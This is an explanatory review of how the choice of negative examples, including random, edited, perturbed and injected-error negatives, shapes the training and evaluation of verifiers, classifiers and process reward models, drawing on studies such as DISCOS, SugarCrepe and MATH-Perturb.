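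Suppose a developer trains a verifier on correct kennel solutions and on copies with one wrong product, such as 21 × 7 = 141. The verifier could learn only to check multiplication. It might then score 98% on new solutions of the same two kinds. If the developer replaced the incorrect ones with solutions that multiply correctly but leave out the number of dogs, the verifier would accept nearly all of them, and its score would fall to about 50%.

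On a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy is

$$
A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(a + \sum_k s_k\, r_k\Big)
$$

where $a$ is the share of positives that the model accepts, $s_k$ is the share of the negatives that are of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is the share of that kind that it rejects. In a matched test, the rejection rates for all other kinds drop out. If two tests differ only in their mix of negatives, the change in accuracy shows how the model treats the kinds that differ.

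A test with different negatives from those used in training should change little else. When models trained on wrong solutions improved in unfamiliar subjects, for instance, answer format may have accounted for part of the gain.

### Random negatives in commonsense data

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DISCOS*, worked with ATOMIC, a database of everyday statements such as "if X is hungry, X wants to have lunch". They trained a model built on BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one event plausibly leads to another. They made negatives in four ways:

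- **Random:** two events drawn at random from a much larger collection.
- **Other relation:** a pair taken from a different relation, such as what X needed beforehand.
- **Reversed:** a pair in the wrong order, such as wanting to be hungry after having lunch.
- **Shuffled:** the first half of one ATOMIC statement with the second half of another.

The table gives accuracy on statements about what X wants. In the mixed test, 60% of the negatives were random, 20% came from other relations, 10% were reversed, and 10% were shuffled.

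| Negatives in training | Random test negatives | Mixed test negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 94.40% | 82.80% |
| Random, other relation, reversed | 93.50% | 86.85% |
| All four kinds | 90.88% | 86.53% |

The model trained on random negatives scored 11.6 points lower on the mixed test, although most of that test's negatives were still random. If the positives were the same in both tests, the formula implies that the model rejected at most 42% of the three kinds of negatives it had not been trained on. It scored 87.16% on a further test without shuffled pairs, which implies that it rejected at most 13% of the shuffled pairs.

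Fang and colleagues explain that random negatives teach a model to recognise ATOMIC's statements instead of common sense. Both halves of a shuffled pair come from ATOMIC, so a model that relies on this shortcut accepts the pair. But some shuffled pairs are probably false negatives. A hungry person might well want to go home, even if ATOMIC doesn't list it. That could be why even the model trained on all four kinds of negatives rejected fewer than half of the shuffled pairs.

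A second commonsense database, ConceptNet, shows a similar gap. *NegatER* (Safavi, Zhu and Koutra, 2021) reports that BERT slightly exceeded the estimated human score of 95% on a standard test with random negatives, many of them nonsense, such as a lawn mower in a pantry. On a new test built for the paper, with negatives that ConceptNet explicitly records as untrue, BERT trained on random negatives scored 75.60%. The training data also changed, so the change in test negatives may not explain the whole difference.

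Training on more plausible negatives raised the score to 76.95%. The published precision and recall imply that the model accepted 27% of false statements instead of 35%, but also rejected 19% of true ones instead of 14%. It had become more likely to reject statements in general, and only slightly better at telling true from false.

### Deductive training and the word "not"

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?*, trained BERT to complete conclusions. Given "A bird can fly" and "A raven is a bird", it had to complete "A … can fly" with "raven". After training, it was right on 98.36% of test items in one dataset. They then negated the conclusions, which made the original answers wrong. BERT gave those answers on 18.63% of the negated items before training and on 98.36% afterwards.

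The error rate on negated items equals the accuracy on ordinary ones, which suggests that the trained model ignored "not". Training did little to discourage this, because Yuan and colleagues built the gap-filling items only from true conclusions. The low error rate before training is weak evidence that BERT could already distinguish negated items from ordinary ones. It gave the expected answer to only 13.15% of the ordinary items, so it rarely produced that word with or without "not".

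A classifier trained on both true and false conclusions had an accuracy of 94.72% on the original test, but only 9.34% when negation reversed every correct verdict. It would have scored 5.28% if it had ignored the negation completely. Training on false conclusions had apparently not taught it that "not" can change the correct verdict.

Changes meant to be harmless also lowered the classifier's accuracy. Replacing words in the premises with synonyms reduced it to 84.48%, and two paraphrasing programs reduced it to 83.86% and 71.14%. The software picked synonyms at random from a dictionary, so some of them may have changed the meaning.

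These results describe models far weaker than later ones. *NumPert* (2025) offers a rough comparison, although it concerns numbers instead of negation. It altered numbers in true claims to make them false and asked models to judge the results. In one setting, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly judged 85 to 91% of the altered claims for four kinds of edit, but only 25% and 22% for the other two. An average over all six would not have shown this difference, just as a matched test does not show how a model handles the kinds of error it leaves out.

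### Edited text and harmless rewordings

A careful human editor can make negatives that differ from the positives only in what determines the label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and those trained on the edited reviews did badly on the originals. Classifiers trained on both did well on both, but they were then being tested on the same kinds of reviews they had been trained on.

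Results on data from other sources have been mixed. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) traces this to a lack of variety in the edits. The features that editors change do matter, but a model trained on the edits may not learn others that also matter. For example, if an editor of kennel solutions always changed a product, the edits would not teach the model to check the number of dogs. Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. If editors often create contradictions by adding "not", the word itself becomes a sign of contradiction.

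Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found that models that match images with captions often failed to notice changes in word order or in which object had which attribute. They fine-tuned one such model, CLIP, using word-swapped captions as negatives. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored much higher on tests built from similar swaps.

*Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning* (2025) describes two common ways to make negative captions. A program either swaps two nouns or hides a word and has a language model fill the gap. Swapping "boy" and "hat" in "A boy wearing a red hat is playing on the beach" gives "A hat wearing a red boy is playing on the beach", which anyone can reject without seeing the picture. Filling a gap might change "boy" to "child", which would produce a false negative because the caption is still correct.

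Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that such nonsense can badly distort a test. On existing benchmarks, models that saw only the captions outperformed the best image-caption models. *SugarCrepe* replaced the swapped captions with fluent, sensible ones written by a language model, then filtered them to remove remaining textual clues. The gains from NegCLIP and similar methods were much smaller on this test than on the earlier benchmarks.

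If every edited caption in training is wrong, a model can learn to reject any caption that differs from the usual wording, and even a test with fluent negatives can miss this. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested models on *hard positives*, which are reworded captions that are still correct. For the boy on the beach, one might replace "wearing" with "in". Adding these captions lowered CLIP's performance by 12.9% and that of versions fine-tuned on hard negatives by up to 38.7%, while people scored 99%.

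Training on edited negatives had made the models more likely to reject harmless rewordings. When Kamath and colleagues trained on hard negatives and hard positives together, the models improved on both. In mathematics, a developer could do the same by pairing each altered solution with a reworded correct one, so that an edit no longer predicts the label.

### Small changes that make the old method fail

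Editing the problem instead of the solution tests whether a model detects when a familiar method no longer applies. If the kennel problem has 4 German Shepherds instead of 3, the same steps still work and give 26 × 7 = 182 kilograms. If there are still 3 German Shepherds but one more Bulldog arrives each day after the first, multiplying the first day's food by seven no longer works. The correct total is 210 kilograms, with 147 for the original dogs and 63 for the new ones.

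In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve annotators edited each problem as little as possible and made sure that the answer changed. The original method still works on the simple version of each problem but not on the hard version.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27% | 94.98% | 78.49% |
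| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47% | 91.04% | 78.14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52% | 58.42% | 38.71% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.78% | 51.61% | 27.24% |

The simple version serves as a control. Since o1-mini's score didn't drop there, an edit alone can't explain its 16-point drop on the hard version. But the hard problems also require more advanced mathematics, so part of the drop reflects their difficulty.

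The wrong answers help to separate the two causes. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version has the three speak in order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both others. Only a third of the possible orders satisfy this, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to this kind of mistake, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

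Showing the large commercial models the original problem and its solution corrected 24 to 40% of their errors on the hard version, but it also caused new errors equal to 18 to 40% of the original number of errors. The two effects nearly cancelled out for most models.

These scores date from February 2025, and models have since improved. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 96.40% on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which uses unmodified MATH problems. Vals AI has retired the test because scores can hardly rise further. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder and tested newer models, including GPT-5. Most lost accuracy, but strong models often lost little. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode fell from 93.33% to 83.33% on rewritten AIME problems, a loss of 3 problems out of 30, and stayed at 100% on rewritten AMC problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 60% to 32.5% on the AMC problems.

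*MATH-Perturb* tests how well models solve problems, but its data would also be suitable for testing verifiers. Pairing an original solution with the hard version of its problem gives a cross-instance negative that is also a near miss, because every step may be sound even though the solution answers a slightly different question. It can't be a false negative, since the annotators made sure that each answer changed.

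### From injected errors to natural ones

Developers can easily insert errors into correct solutions and know exactly where each one is. A verifier trained on these errors is useful only if it also catches errors that models make on their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* measured this transfer on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles.

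In training, a fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four injected errors, each followed by a statement that a mistake had been made and then the correct step. For the test, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and let the trained model continue. This error was either injected or a natural one made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

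| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

To check whether the injected errors for multiplication covered the natural ones, the researchers took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 injected errors for the same step. These included the exact natural error in 99% of cases for Gemma 3 and 95.3% for Qwen2.5. A list of error types can therefore be almost complete and still not prepare a model for natural errors.

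The likely reason is where the errors occur. An injector that changes 15 + 6 = 21 to 15 + 6 = 31 usually picks a step the model can do, so the model can detect that the text disagrees with its own result. A natural error occurs where a similar model got the step wrong, so repeating the calculation may give the same wrong result. This fits the finding that models often output that a step was wrong and then repeated the mistake. Injecting errors only at steps the model tends to get wrong would test this explanation.

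A separate verifier doesn't necessarily share the solver's weaknesses. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on chains of formal logic. A program inserted an error at a chosen step, checked that the step didn't follow from the earlier ones, and recalculated everything after it. A language model then rewrote the chains in ordinary prose.

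The training helped somewhat with natural errors. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight solutions to each logic problem, average accuracy was 0.528 if the untrained model chose among them, 0.575 if the best competing verifier did, and 0.591 if the trained verifier did. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first error in mathematics solutions that other models wrote, the F1 score out of 100 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. Chi and Wang call these scores low. ProcessBench differs from the training data in both subject and source of errors, so it is unclear from this test which difference limits the transfer.

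Finding the first error is hard even for much stronger models. On 100 of the synthetic chains, GPT-5 classified 86.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in 57.5% of the chains. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of the chains.

Another approach changes the errors as the verifier learns. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trained a generator to write errors that the verifier fails to detect, while the verifier learned to detect them. Solvers were 3.4 points more accurate with the resulting verifier than with the strongest competing one, and 5.3 points more accurate on tasks unlike those in training. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the verifier learned more than the surface features of one set of errors.

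Recent general models stay fairly accurate when errors are injected into their reasoning, even without special training. When *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into chains of thought, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 99% to 96% for Qwen3-235B. These models might still miss their own mistakes more often than injected ones, as the multiplication and Sudoku models did.

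### Checks for a sound study

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a reward model on seven kinds of flawed reasoning, including arithmetic slips, wrong units, missing cases and long passages without content. The aim was for the model to recognize sound reasoning in general, not just detect one flaw. A developer could check whether this worked by training on six kinds and testing on the seventh, repeating this for each kind, and then testing on natural errors from a model not used in training.

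*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) built 677 pairs of grade-school problems that differ only in names or number format, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It counts a *flip* when a model solves the original but not the reworded version. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that the correct answer to such problems is not in dispute, so a change in accuracy after a harmless edit reflects fragility. Flips in the opposite direction also need to be counted, because some flips happen by chance. If a model had an independent 90% chance of solving each version, 9% of pairs would flip in each direction, although the rewording had no effect on average. For a verifier, the equivalent control is a reworded correct solution, which it should still accept.

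If a baseline model can pick out the negatives from the answers alone, without seeing the questions, the negatives may contain a shortcut, as the nonsensical captions did. Style can also reveal the negatives when only one side of each pair is machine-written. A high baseline score doesn't always mean the negatives are flawed, though, because some errors are visible without the question. A reader can see that 21 × 7 = 141 is wrong without reading the kennel problem, but would need the problem to notice that a solution has left out a dog. Reporting the baseline score separately for each kind of error would show which kinds require the question.

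Safavi and colleagues ran every version five times with different random seeds. With RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, random negatives averaged 75.55% and one set of plausible negatives averaged 76.29%, with standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.59 points. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.73 points, almost as large as the 0.74-point gain. With one run of each, random negatives would have scored higher about one time in six.
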